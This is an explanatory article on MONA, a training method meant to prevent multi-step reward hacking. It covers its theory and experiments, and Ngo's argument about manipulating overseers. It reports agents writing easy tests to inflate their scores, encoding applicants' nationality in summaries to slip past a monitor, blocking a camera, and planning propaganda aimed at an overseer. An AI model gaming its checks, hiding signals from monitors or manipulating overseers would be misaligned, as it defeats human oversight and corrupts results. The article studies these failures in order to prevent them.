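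According to Theorem 3.1, when a MONA agent takes action *a*ᵢ, it has a control incentive on *s*ᵢ, the state that the action produces, and on the two rewards for that action, *r*ᴵᵢ and *r*ᴬᵢ, but not on any later state or reward. An agent trained with ordinary RL has a control incentive on all states and rewards from step *i* to the end. In the formulas above, *s*ᵢ is instead the state in which the agent chooses *a*ᵢ.

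The proof relies on an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues (2021). In a diagram with one decision, a control incentive on an item *X* is possible exactly when arrows lead from the decision to *X* and then from *X* to a counted reward. Under ordinary RL, every later reward counts, and for any later step *j* there is a path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

This path passes through every state from *i* to *j*, so the agent has a control incentive on all of them. Under MONA, the only paths to a counted reward are

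$$a_i \to s_i \to r^I_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_i \to s_i \to r^A_i$$

The action still affects later states, but those states don't affect the reward the agent optimizes when choosing that action. For instance, easy tests still lead to a higher program score, but that score isn't part of the agent's reward for choosing the tests.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of MONA, and it is useful mainly because the diagram makes the assumptions visible. In the diagram, approval depends only on the immediate result of the action. If an overseer waited to see the program's score before approving the tests, the diagram would need another arrow from the score to the approval, and the incentive to raise the score would return. The rule shows only where an incentive can exist, not how strong it is.

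### Incentives and goals that remain

A MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of convincing a human rater that an action will have good results. The models that Wen and colleagues studied became better at convincing people of wrong answers after RLHF, although the researchers had not intended this. This happened within single responses, so MONA would not have prevented it.

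Myopic optimization stops rewarding an agent for corrupting an overseer's future approval. If a chatbot wins a user's trust before giving bad advice, its early messages get no credit for the user's later approval. But they could still get credit for being friendly if the overseer likes friendliness for its own sake.

MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks such as hard-coding. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with scalable oversight, meaning methods that help overseers judge work they could not reliably evaluate alone.

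MONA also does not control goals that come from sources other than this reward, such as character training or earlier training. An agent with such goals could plan a multi-step hack even though RL never encouraged it to. It might also choose one action that forces its later actions to follow a plan. Lindner told Filan that an agent that already plans ahead could reason about myopic training and try to prevent it from removing the agent's plans. Richard Ngo raised a related concern in 2020.

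### Longer optimization horizons

Developers can choose a method between MONA and ordinary RL by counting the rewards for the next few steps. Farquhar and colleagues call this *M*-step myopia. In their experiments, *M* = 1 is MONA, and with that way of counting the agent chooses its action to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^I_i + \gamma\, r^I_{i+1} + \dots + \gamma^{M-1} r^I_{i+M-1} + r^A_{i+M-1}\big]$$

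(The formula they print includes one more step.) The agent learns from real rewards within the horizon and from the overseer's forecast beyond it.

A limited horizon excludes rewards past a cutoff, while a discount factor only shrinks them. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1,000 ten steps later would still add almost 1 point to the return. With *M* = 3, it would add nothing, though the next two rewards could still count in full.

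A longer horizon generally makes an agent more capable, but it also lets the agent learn more hacks. The programming task has only two steps, so setting *M* = 2 would give the test-writing step full credit for the program's score and restore the incentive to write easy tests. In the grid world, the agent can learn a hack when the horizon is long enough to connect blocking the camera with the reward for the second box.

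Rewards beyond the horizon can also have an indirect effect when *M* is greater than 1. In a three-step task with *M* = 2, the first action gets credit for the first two rewards, and the second action gets credit for the last two. The third reward therefore affects the agent's second action, which changes the return from the first. Farquhar and colleagues consider this effect hard to predict, though probably less harmful than training on the third reward directly.

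Versions of the method also differ in how they count approval. In their grid-world experiments, Farquhar and colleagues added approval to the reward at every step within the horizon. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* defines the objective as a discounted sum of approvals over the horizon, with no separate immediate reward. When the horizon is longer than one step, both versions credit an early action with later approval, so an agent could learn to win the overseer's trust in one step to get higher approval in the next.

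### Choosing the size of a step

A one-step horizon protects against multi-step hacks only if the steps are small enough. If the agent wrote its tests and program in one output, and the designers gave that output a single score, MONA would train it exactly as ordinary RL does.

Many tasks have a natural step, such as one turn in a conversation or one request to a website. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest step they can evaluate accurately, while keeping it safely smaller than the agent would need to cause unacceptable harm in a single step. The step could be quite long for a weak agent, but it might have to be very short for an agent far more capable than people, and nobody knows how short.

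Lindner gave Filan the example of a research agent. The developers might let the agent work for an hour and ask whether its approach to the problem is good, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the final result. He suggested deciding how long the agent can safely work by studying what harm it could do in a given time and testing how well the overseers evaluate work of different lengths. With better oversight, the agent could work longer between evaluations.

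Steps can also be too small. An overseer may not be able to tell what a single mouse click is for, but could more easily judge a group of clicks that completes a form. Designers therefore need steps that are long enough to have a recognisable purpose but too short to contain a serious hack. They cannot calculate the upper limit exactly without knowing how long the hack is, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

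### Why there is no guarantee

One might expect an agent with a longer horizon always to get at least as much total reward as one with a shorter horizon. Farquhar and colleagues disprove this with a small example. An agent makes one choice between an upper path and a lower path, then collects three rewards. Lindner gave Filan the individual rewards from memory, and they add up to the published totals:

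| Path | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Sum of first two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | 9 | −91 |

An agent with a horizon of one step compares 1 with −1, takes the upper path and ends with 91. An agent with a horizon of two steps compares −9 with 9, takes the lower path and ends with −91. An agent with a horizon of three steps takes the upper path again. The one-step agent did well by luck, because the path with the better first reward also had the better total.

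An agent can find a hack by the same kind of luck. If the reward of 100 came from an exploit, the one-step agent would still reach it because the first step on that path also gives 1 point, even though training never credited the agent's choice with the reward of 100. A short horizon therefore does not rule out every hack that takes more steps than the horizon covers.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that finding a hack by accident is much less dangerous than training an agent to look for one. They also think it highly unlikely that a myopic agent would find and exploit a long hack without explicit planning, since plans that look good but are secretly bad are hard to find in the real world. They do not prove this judgement about real tasks, and it is less reassuring for hacks that begin with an ordinary, useful action such as opening a file.

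A proof would need an assumption that excludes such accidents. Lindner told Filan that one could assume an agent acting at random would almost never run into a hack, but that the researchers had not found a set of assumptions they were happy with. Filan suggested assuming that each reward is usually close to the one before it. Two steps of reward would then normally predict the distant future better than one, and examples with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 would be very unlikely. Lindner liked the idea, but neither of them worked out the details.

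### Earlier versions of the idea

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described approval-directed agents in 2014. In his proposal, which appears in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent named Arthur estimates how highly a person named Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano accepted that Arthur might not act optimally, because some actions have results that Hugh would like but cannot foresee. In chess, for example, Arthur would choose the moves Hugh thought were best, even if stronger ones existed.

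Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, combined this idea with protection against agents that tamper with their feedback. Because their approval already takes long-term consequences into account, they train on it with a discount factor of 0, as earlier methods based on human approval had done. They also have the agent independently pick two actions at each step, one to carry out and one, called the query, for the overseer to judge. Training uses only the feedback on the query.

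Suppose the agent can work, which the overseer rates at 1, or press a button, which the overseer rates at 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the next feedback. If the agent gets feedback on the action it takes, pressing the button scores 10 and working scores 1, so it learns to press the button. With decoupled approval, an agent that presses the button 5% of the time adds an average of 0.5 to the feedback on every query. Working then averages 1.5 and pressing the button averages 0.5, so working still scores 1 higher.

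The general proof has the same structure. If δ is the true approval of query *k* and *c* is the amount added by tampering, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

The agent chooses the query independently of the action that caused the tampering, so the two parts of the last term can be averaged separately. The final average is always zero, so tampering does not affect the average update.

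This works only if tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every query. If the button raised the feedback only for pressing it, the agent could still learn to press it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering break this assumption. Their theory also assumes that the overseer knows the environment well enough to give accurate approval.

Farquhar and colleagues describe decoupled approval as similar to MONA but dependent on stronger assumptions. However, it does address an agent's incentive to take actions that corrupt its own approval, which MONA leaves in place. Uesato and colleagues also describe a simpler protection, in which a person scores each proposed action before the agent carries it out. The action's effects then cannot change its score, although the wording of the proposal could still mislead the person.

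### Process supervision and RLHF

Lindner told Filan that the MONA project began as a study of process supervision, a term people used in two ways. Some meant what is now called MONA, in which an overseer judges each step and training does not credit that step with later rewards. Others meant only that each step gets a reward. The second meaning is now the usual one, especially in the training of reasoning models, where developers typically reward individual steps but still optimize the sum of those rewards.

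In the programming task, ordinary process supervision would add the program's score to the grade for the tests, so it would favour easy tests. MONA would favour thorough tests because it would use only the grade.

Lindner calls RLHF, the method of training chatbots on human judgements, "kind of MONA already" because developers typically optimize one reply at a time. If a person rates a reply partly by how much it will help with the rest of the conversation, the rating also reflects some foresight. If developers instead trained the chatbot on the total rating over a whole conversation, an early reply would get credit for later ratings, as in ordinary RL.

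MONA applies this short-sighted training to agents that take many actions in an environment, where developers might otherwise train on the final result. The training can use rewards from the environment as well as human judgements, and a developer can lengthen the horizon so that the agent learns from a few real consequences. In ordinary RLHF, a chatbot's single reply is usually the whole episode, so there are no later rewards to exclude.

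## Experiments comparing ordinary RL with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks: writing tests and a program, deciding loan applications, and pushing boxes in the grid world with the camera. Within each task, both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary RL credited early steps with later rewards. If an agent learns to hack under ordinary RL but not under MONA, that credit is the likely cause. Comparisons of finished models could not isolate this cause.

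### The shared design

Each language task has only two steps. Both methods used the reward for the first step (the grade for the tests, or a monitor's penalty for the loan summary) as the overseer's approval, so MONA had no extra information about what counts as a hack.

The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model Google released in 2024. Farquhar and colleagues used each method to train it ten times on the programming task and five times on the loan task, varying the order of the examples and the random choice of tokens. They chose training settings under which both methods worked, and did not tune the settings towards a particular result.

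The agents had nowhere to write out a plan for a hack in secret. In the programming task, the prompt asked for code without any explanation. In the loan task, the agent could reason in its summary, but the monitor read everything it wrote there. The agents could still have planned a hack internally, but the results fit the earlier argument that reward can build up a multi-step hack without the agent wanting reward or planning to get it.

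Other researchers can rerun only the grid world experiment exactly, because Farquhar and colleagues released its code. For the language tasks, they published prompts, data recipes and sample transcripts, but they could not share proprietary details of their training procedure.

### Writing tests and programs

The programming problems came from a public collection called Mostly Basic Python Problems. Farquhar and colleagues found many of them ambiguous or wrong, so they had a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rewrite them, add new ones and prepare ten to twenty reference tests for each. The larger model then solved every problem 20 times, and the researchers discarded those on which its solutions disagreed too much. They kept 1,149 problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation.

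The reference tests did not affect the agent's reward, so they could measure true performance. They do so imperfectly, because the filter removes ambiguous problems but not mistakes that Gemini 1.5 Pro makes every time.

Ordinary RL earned more observed reward than MONA, but its programs did badly on the reference tests, where MONA's did better. Farquhar and colleagues plot these scores over training but do not state final figures in the text. They point out that MONA's observed reward is lower almost by definition, since only ordinary RL tries to maximise the total. The result on the reference tests matters more, because neither method trained on them.

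The transcripts show the same difference. After about 500 updates, the ordinary RL agent was repeating one sorted list ten times, while the MONA agent solved the same problem by calling Python's sorting function. On the problem of capitalising the first and last letters of each word, the MONA agent had earlier tested whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space. Both agents tried easy tests during training, but only ordinary RL reinforced them.

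#### The "bad programmer" prompt

The researchers asked the model to act as a bad programmer because it had already trained so much on similar problems that it had little left to learn. This prompt could have encouraged the hack, since weak programmers gain the most from easy tests. However, Farquhar and colleagues report that without the prompt, ordinary RL still led to the hack and MONA still did not. The prompt mainly affects how much the MONA agent appears to improve, because the agent learned nothing new without it. Some of its improvement may therefore have come from recovering skills that the prompt had suppressed, which is probably easier than learning new ones. The researchers also suspect that the prompt changed exploration and learning in subtle ways.

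In early versions of the task, the model rarely tried any reward hack, and ordinary RL and MONA both produced well-behaved agents. The published result therefore comes from a version adjusted so that the model could find the hack, and it doesn't show how often ordinary RL would lead to hacking in an unadjusted task.

#### The length penalty

The penalty for long programs discouraged hard-coding, which Lindner told Filan happened more often under ordinary RL than under MONA, though he did not know why. But the penalty also made easy tests more attractive. At 0.002 points per character, it ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 points for typical programs, which is large when passing every test earns 1 point. Suppose a correct program takes 250 characters, while a program that always returns zero takes about 35:

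| Tests | Program | Score for passing tests | Length penalty | Program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Correct, 250 characters | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ten copies of one test with the answer 0 | Always returns 0, 35 characters | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

The earlier worked example ignored program length, so an agent that always wrote correct programs had no reason to prefer easy tests. With the length penalty, even that agent would gain 0.43 points by writing easy tests. Farquhar and colleagues also think the penalty made the hack particularly strong. The penalty applied equally to ordinary RL and MONA, so it does not explain why only ordinary RL led to hacking. But without it, ordinary RL might have learned the hack more slowly or less completely.

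The penalty can also favor bad programs within a single step. On a yes-or-no problem that needs a 400-character solution, a correct program would earn 0.20, while a short program that always answered "yes" would earn about 0.43 if half of the tests expected that answer. MONA does not remove this incentive, although the agent's improvement on the reference tests suggests that the incentive did little damage here.

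### Loan decisions

For the loan task, in which the agent decides from its own summary of an application, Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that nationality would be a better guide than the applicant's finances:

1. They picked an age, income, gender, education and occupation at random. They set expenses close to income, with random differences that were typically about 10% of income.
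2. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise.
3. They reversed 30% of the labels at random.
4. They made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English.

Cash flow (whether income exceeds expenses) therefore matches the label 70% of the time, and nationality matches it every time. The agent earned 1 point for a decision that matched the label and lost 1 point otherwise. An agent that relied only on cash flow would average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. Only nationality indicates which labels the researchers reversed, so an agent that reliably scores above 0.4 must be getting information about nationality.

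A separate copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did not change during training, monitored the summaries by rating each from 0 to 10 on how much it discussed or hinted at nationality. The agent lost 0.1 points for each point of the rating.

MONA ended close to the limit of 0.4, while ordinary RL scored well above it. The monitor hardly ever penalized either agent, and the average penalty was below 0.002 out of a possible 1.

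#### Swapping the applicant's nationality

To check that nationality caused the decisions, Farquhar and colleagues changed it in each application and left everything else alone, including the correct label. An agent that ignores nationality should score the same as before, and one that relies on it should do much worse:

| How the agent decides | Average reward on original applications | Average reward after the swap |
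|---|---|---|
| By cash flow alone | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| By nationality alone | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The swap greatly reduced the ordinary RL agent's reward but barely changed the MONA agent's. This is stronger evidence than the high score alone because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

One pair of summaries shows how the agent conveyed nationality. The applicant was a 38-year-old teacher who earned 61,468 dollars a year and spent 61,113. The agent wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio when the application described her as Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when it described her as English. In other negative summaries, the agent criticized the application for not including a credit history, although none of the applications did. Farquhar and colleagues describe the main signal as sentiment, but Lindner told Filan that they do not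 know exactly how the agent encoded nationality.

#### The accidental reversal of the monitor

In one run of the experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned points for mentioning nationality. The results barely changed. The ordinary RL agent still conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries instead of mentioning it.

With the sign reversed, an agent could have earned up to 1 extra point for openly discussing nationality in the summary, and another point for making every decision correctly. An agent that hid nationality could earn at most the second point. The agent still failed to learn the better strategy, probably because it almost never tried it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, and they speculate that ordinary safety training had taught it to avoid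 open bias.

The monitor's penalty for openness cannot have been necessary for the agent to learn to hide nationality, since the agent hid it even when openness was rewarded. A developer could therefore get hidden signals without ever training against a monitor, if earlier training had made the model reluctant to state something that later helped it earn reward.

If the MONA agent's results also stayed the same despite the reversal, it did not mention nationality even though its immediate reward favoured doing so. Its good behaviour would then have depended partly on the model's existing habits.

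#### When the two steps began to work together

As described earlier, Farquhar and colleagues had an untrained copy of the model make decisions from the agent's summaries. If *R* is the reward when the agent decides and *R*′ is the reward when the untrained model decides, the importance of the agent's own decision is

$$A = \frac{R - R'}{R}$$

Under ordinary RL, *A* rose from a low level to roughly 50%, about the same as MONA's, as a coordinated hack replaced the single-step one. The single-step hack came first because it was easier, requiring no coordination between the steps. This also explains why hacking returns when approval is based on a frozen model's decisions.

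Very different agents can have the same value of *A*. With MONA's reward near 0.4, the untrained model would earn about 0.2 from the MONA agent's neutral summaries. If the ordinary RL agent earned close to 1, the untrained model would earn about 0.5 from that agent's summaries, more than any decision-maker could earn on average without information about nationality. In that case, the slant would still influence other readers at the end of training, even after the agent had learned to decode it better.

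#### What MONA trained in this task

The monitor almost never flagged a summary, so nearly every summary earned the same reward of zero, and MONA gave the model almost no direct feedback on its summaries. Updates to the decision step could still have changed the summaries as a side effect, but the experiment largely compares training summaries on the outcome of the decision with not training them.

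Summaries can stay useful without training if the task is easy enough. Lindner told Filan that each application contained perhaps five to ten relevant facts, and that the agent could repeat them all because the researchers set no tight limit on length. He expects MONA would have done worse with long applications and short summaries. In that case, a developer could add a grader to check whether a summary contained the relevant information, and the grader still would not reward a hidden signal.

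Filan also raised the concern that an untrained model might accidentally write slightly different summaries for Welsh and English applicants. MONA rewards the decision step for using any such difference, so the agent could learn to decode a signal that nobody had taught it to send. Lindner thought this may have failed to happen because the training was too weak or the model was not good enough at decoding, and he was unsure whether stronger training would change that. He thought accidental leaks were much more likely when the secret is a choice between two nationalities than when it contains more information.

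This possibility limits how far the loan result extends to more capable models. They might notice differences that Gemini 1.5 Flash missed, and MONA would reinforce using those differences in the final decision. That would be a single-step problem, because it would not depend on crediting the summary for what came later.

### The grid world with the camera

Farquhar and colleagues used the grid world to study much longer tasks. An episode could last 50 moves on a four-by-four grid, with the hole in the bottom left corner and the camera looking along the bottom row. They placed the agent and boxes at random but never put a box on the edge, so the camera always started with a clear view.

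The researchers could also write an ideal reward that captured exactly what they wanted. It gave 1 point for the first box and took away 1 point for every further box. They used it to compute a policy that pushed in a single box as quickly as possible. The approval for a move came from the value of the resulting position for this policy. Blocking the camera gained no approval, because the policy would not use the blocked view to push in a second box.

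The trained agents' behaviour was computed with value iteration, in which each round takes one more move into account. One round gives the MONA agent's behaviour, and 50 rounds cover the entire episode.

With accurate approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the optimization horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack took few moves and eventually from all of them.

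MONA removed the agent's reason to block the camera and move the second box beside the hole, but it did not fix the faulty reward. If someone else had already done both, the MONA agent would still have had an immediate reason to push the box in, because the reward gave 1 point for that move.

#### Noisy approval

The researchers then added random errors to the approval to imitate an overseer who sometimes misjudges a move. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, because it had to rely more on the rewards it could foresee. The horizon at which hacking began hardly changed. Noise therefore narrowed the range of horizons that were both useful and safe without eliminating it. Lindner, speaking from memory, gave Filan an example range of about 5 to 15 moves. He had expected noise to do more damage.

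Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent without approval. It needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, nearly as large as the reward for a box. Bad approval can be less safe than none because errors of that size can make blocking the camera look valuable by chance.

Random errors are a mild test, as Lindner acknowledged, because an agent cannot learn to exploit them the way it can exploit a consistent mistake. The overseer in this experiment also began with perfect knowledge of how to do the task, so the researchers could have trained the agent to copy the overseer instead.

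Larger grids gave similar results, although both the task and the hack needed longer horizons. In another version, the researchers used four partly transparent boxes and varied how many the agent needed to block the camera, from one to three. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it began to hack.

#### Neural networks in the grid world

For the neural networks mentioned earlier, which had to find the hack by trial and error, Farquhar and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method. They ran each version ten times. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* gives the final rates:

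| Behaviour | Ordinary RL | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked the reward | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Failed the task | 0.7% | 0.1% |

These figures come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they are not an independent replication. The contrast is very large, but the MONA agent received accurate approval feedback on every move, which no developer could provide on a complicated task. The 2026 reproduction also tried approval from learned models in short pilot runs, which are mainly evidence about how much capability agents lose under MONA.

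MONA can reduce hacking in two ways. It removes the reward for preparing a hack, and it leads the agent towards approved moves early in training, so the agent may never discover the hack. If MONA worked only in the second way, it would offer little protection against an agent that already knew how to hack.

To test whether MONA changes what training reinforces as well as what the agent explores, Farquhar and colleagues used it to train a network that always hacked. The network stopped hacking and learned to push in one box, in about as many updates as a new network needed to learn the task. The published curve shows the best of three runs by observed reward, though the researchers say that all three behaved similarly. This result is the clearest evidence that MONA changes both. It is weaker evidence about an agent that would deliberately resist training, since a small network in a grid world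 has no understanding of its own training.

### The auction task

The auction task did not produce a useful comparison, because agents trained with ordinary RL ended up bidding to their limits, which left no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent. MONA agents started with low bids and raised them to their limits, as Farquhar and colleagues expected. For these agents, a "step" was a complete auction, however many rounds of bidding it took.

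### What the experiments can establish

The three main tasks give good evidence for the mechanism behind MONA. Ordinary RL reinforced the preparatory step in all of them, and removing the later reward from that step stopped that reinforcement. The nationality swap and the network that unlearned the hack rule out some simpler explanations. The tasks also involve quite different hacks (weakening an evaluation, sending hidden signals and blocking a sensor), so the result is less likely to depend on one unusual reward.

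The experiments cannot show how common multi-step reward hacking is in real systems, because Farquhar and colleagues designed each task to contain a loophole. They also report that some versions produced no hacking. They call the tasks "model organisms", after the simple animals that biologists breed to study a disease. A study of this kind can show how a failure develops and whether a treatment works on it.

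Having only two steps probably made the hacks easier for ordinary RL to learn. The reward for the program arrived immediately after the tests, with little unrelated behaviour in between to add noise.

Having only two steps per episode also made the task easier for MONA, because the overseer had to judge only one preparatory action each time. In a hundred-step episode, it would have to recognise useful preparation repeatedly, often before its purpose was clear. A few wrong judgements could leave the agent unable to finish the task, even if none encouraged a hack. The grid world had more steps, but its overseer began with a perfect solution.

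A newer model could widen or narrow the gap between ordinary RL and MONA, because its improvements could affect the two methods differently. A model that programs better would gain less from tests that hide its mistakes, though a length penalty would still reward short programs. A more capable model might also prepare hacks that look better to the grader, or find hidden information in summaries that it had no incentive to slant.

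The programming task is also unlike normal software development. A developer who had good reference tests would use them as the reward, which would remove the loophole. Farquhar and colleagues intended the task to represent work that has no such tests, so the agent has to help define success. Lindner conceded to Filan that nobody would build a coding agent this way, and said realistic demonstrations were the main thing the project had failed to achieve. The team had begun with more complicated tasks, but the language models of the time tried too few sensible strategies for any RL method to improve them.

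Lindner expected such experiments to become much easier as agents improved. He suggested starting with a task where developers want the best possible agent, then comparing different ways of providing approval. He also wanted to study models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If developers reward both the final answer and reasoning that looks good, such a model could learn to hide useful information in its reasoning, much as the agent hid nationality in its summaries.

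No larger or more realistic comparison of MONA with ordinary RL appears to have been published by October 2026. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* stays within the small grid world and leaves out both language tasks. Work on other remedies has a similar gap. Deng and colleagues studied hacks within single responses and left training over several turns to future research. They suggest that exploitation may become more pronounced in multi-turn training, because an agent can reach it through a series of intermediate actions.

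## What happens when approval depends on outcomes

A MONA overseer forecasts how useful an action will be without seeing what follows. Developers might want to improve this forecast by checking the action's actual results. But if the approval for an early step depends on a later reward, training again credits the step with that reward. This restores the incentive to prepare a hack, even though the optimization horizon is still one step.

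Farquhar and colleagues require that approval not depend on observed consequences. This rules out several automatic ways of producing step-level rewards, such as running many continuations from an intermediate point and counting how many succeed. The resulting grade is an outcome reward given early, although it looks like a judgement of the step.

### Six ways to construct approval

Between a pure forecast and a full replay there are many intermediate methods. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

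| How the overseer decides what to approve | What enters from outcomes | Multi-step hacks that can return |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Only the overseer's own expectations | Those whose early steps would also help the overseer's plan |
| 2. Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer's expectations about the agent | Those with a good result the overseer foresees and a bad route they miss |
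| 3. Asks a more capable predictor | A better forecast of the outcome | Those the predictor notices but the overseer does not |
| 4. Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality | The reward the overseer obtains | Those the overseer can complete without realising it |
| 5. Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The reward the agent obtains there | Those that work in the simulator |
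| 6. Has the agent finish the task in the real environment | The real return | All those that ordinary RL reinforces |

The grid world with the camera shows how these methods differ. Suppose the agent has just pushed a box in front of the camera, which will let it score with two boxes instead of one.

With the first method, the overseer imagines pushing a single box into the hole. Blocking the camera doesn't help with that, so it earns no approval. This is one of the safest methods but also the most restrictive, because the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan.

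The second method requires less of the overseer, who only has to judge whether the move will help the agent. People can often evaluate a plan they could not have produced or carried out. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments.

The fourth method can fail even if the overseer is honest. After the agent blocks the camera, the overseer takes over and pushes a box into the hole, but the episode does not end. If the overseer concludes that the task is unfinished and pushes in the other box, they score 2 points, and the agent's move gets the credit. More generally, an agent that can influence the overseer's actions has an incentive to begin a hack and lead the overseer to finish it.

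With the fifth method, the result depends on what the simulator includes. If it models the camera's line of sight, the agent can score twice in the simulation, and the blocking move earns high approval. If it always ends the episode after one box, blocking gains nothing. A simulator can therefore remove hacks that rely on details it leaves out. Farquhar and colleagues consider this method better than nothing but think it gives up most of MONA's benefit, since a developer could just as well use ordinary RL in the simulator.

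The sixth method is ordinary RL under another name. The overseer waits for the rewards that follow the action and uses their sum as the approval:

$$r^A(s_i,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\big]$$

Adding this to the immediate reward gives the full return, so the two training methods aim for the same policy.

An overseer with good enough forecasts can recreate ordinary RL without replaying anything. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy when the approval equals the value that an optimal policy would obtain from the next state, and they present this as proof that MONA can in principle perform as well as any method. "Optimal" here means optimal for the environment's reward, including its faults. In the grid world, the optimal policy for the observed reward blocks the camera, so approval calculated from that policy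 would teach the agent to block it. The researchers avoided this in their experiments by calculating approval from a policy that was optimal for the *ideal* reward.

### A frozen model finishes the loan task

Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the fourth method on the loan task, replacing the overseer with a model that was frozen during training. The agent summarized an application, and the frozen model used the summary to accept or reject the loan. The reward for that decision then served as approval for the summary.

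The agent gets no credit here for cooperating with its own later decision, but it still gets credit for influencing the frozen model. It quickly learned to convey applicants' nationalities through the tone of its summaries, which led the frozen model to use nationality without mentioning it. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the agent's own loan decisions also changed. They had not found this dependence when a language model rated the summaries directly.

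As a rough calculation, suppose the frozen model decides by cash flow when the summary is neutral and is right 70% of the time, for an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. If a slanted summary raises its accuracy to 85%, the average becomes 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. The slant is therefore worth 0.3 points to the agent when it writes the summary, even without a longer optimization horizon.

Farquhar and colleagues describe this as the return of multi-step reward hacking, although elsewhere they classify a summary that sways an ordinary decision-maker as a single-step hack. Both descriptions can apply. The agent learns to slant the summary for the frozen model in the first step, and it can learn to interpret that slant in the decision step, which has its own reward. The two steps then work together even though the summary's reward never depended on the agent's own decision.

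The failure occurred because approval reflected the bias that the researchers had built into the loan data. If the labels had depended only on cash flow, a summary that made a solvent applicant sound risky would have led to wrong decisions and lost approval. The experiment therefore shows that approval based on outcomes reproduces errors in how developers measure those outcomes, but not that such approval is harmful when the measure is sound.

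### Accurate predictions without reasons

An overseer might try to avoid relying on observed outcomes by using a better forecaster, as in the third method. One candidate is a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts whose payout depends on a future event. The price serves as a forecast because traders can profit from information it does not yet reflect.

Suppose a contract on the loan task pays 1 dollar if the agent's decision matches the label. With a neutral summary, traders expect a match 70% of the time, so the contract sells for about 70 cents. With a slanted summary, some traders notice that the tone reveals the applicant's nationality, and they buy until the price reaches, say, 95 cents. An overseer who bases approval on the price will then reward the slanted summary more, without knowing why the price is higher.

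The traders in this example forecast the reward correctly and earn money for doing so, but they have no reason to tell the overseer that the agent will obtain it in an unwanted way. Farquhar and colleagues call this a principal-agent problem, in which someone acting on another person's behalf has different incentives from that person. The same problem could arise if the overseer commissioned a research team and read only its final estimate.

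Lindner told Filan that a market might still work if all its traders were like the overseer and did not think of the hack. It could fail if even some of them thought of it. A more accurate market can therefore be less safe, because its traders are more likely to find hacks that the overseer cannot see.

The overseer could instead have traders bet on, for example, whether an expert panel would approve of the agent's conduct after a full investigation. Traders who noticed the slant would then bet against the summary if they expected the panel to find it. But if they expected the panel to miss it, they would again push up the price of the hack, because the bets would pay out on the wrong answer. Forecasting the panel's verdict can save the panel time, but it can't correct for what the panel doesn't know when it settles the bets.

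### Ngo's argument that imagined futures can also mislead

Even an overseer who uses no market has to think about what an action will lead to. In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that this undermines much of the case for myopic training. His argument about manipulation has four main premises:

1. An agent trained only on immediate approval becomes good at long tasks only if the overseer can predict which actions will help.
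2. For a complicated plan, the overseer has to predict the agent's later actions in some detail.
3. A prediction detailed enough to evaluate such a plan will often be detailed enough to include its manipulative parts.
4. An overseer who imagines those parts can fall for them, as they might if they saw them.

An overseer whose approval depends on outcomes will approve of the first step of a manipulative plan, and myopic training will reinforce that step. Ngo concluded that manipulation is about as serious a problem for myopic agents as for equally capable non-myopic ones.

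His main example is an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time. The agent plans a book containing pro-AI propaganda. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer imagines how the book will continue, finds the imagined propaganda persuasive and gives the paragraph a slightly higher score. Training has therefore rewarded the agent for planning to manipulate the overseer, although the overseer has seen only one harmless paragraph.

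Ngo argued that if an overseer's forecast were too vague to contain effective propaganda, it would also be useless for many legitimate tasks. An overseer training an agent to build a rocket has to know which nuts and bolts the rocket will need months later to reward the agent for making the right ones. Ngo thought engineering plans generally depend on details more than persuasion does, so a forecast detailed enough for the rocket would probably be detailed enough to reproduce the propaganda.

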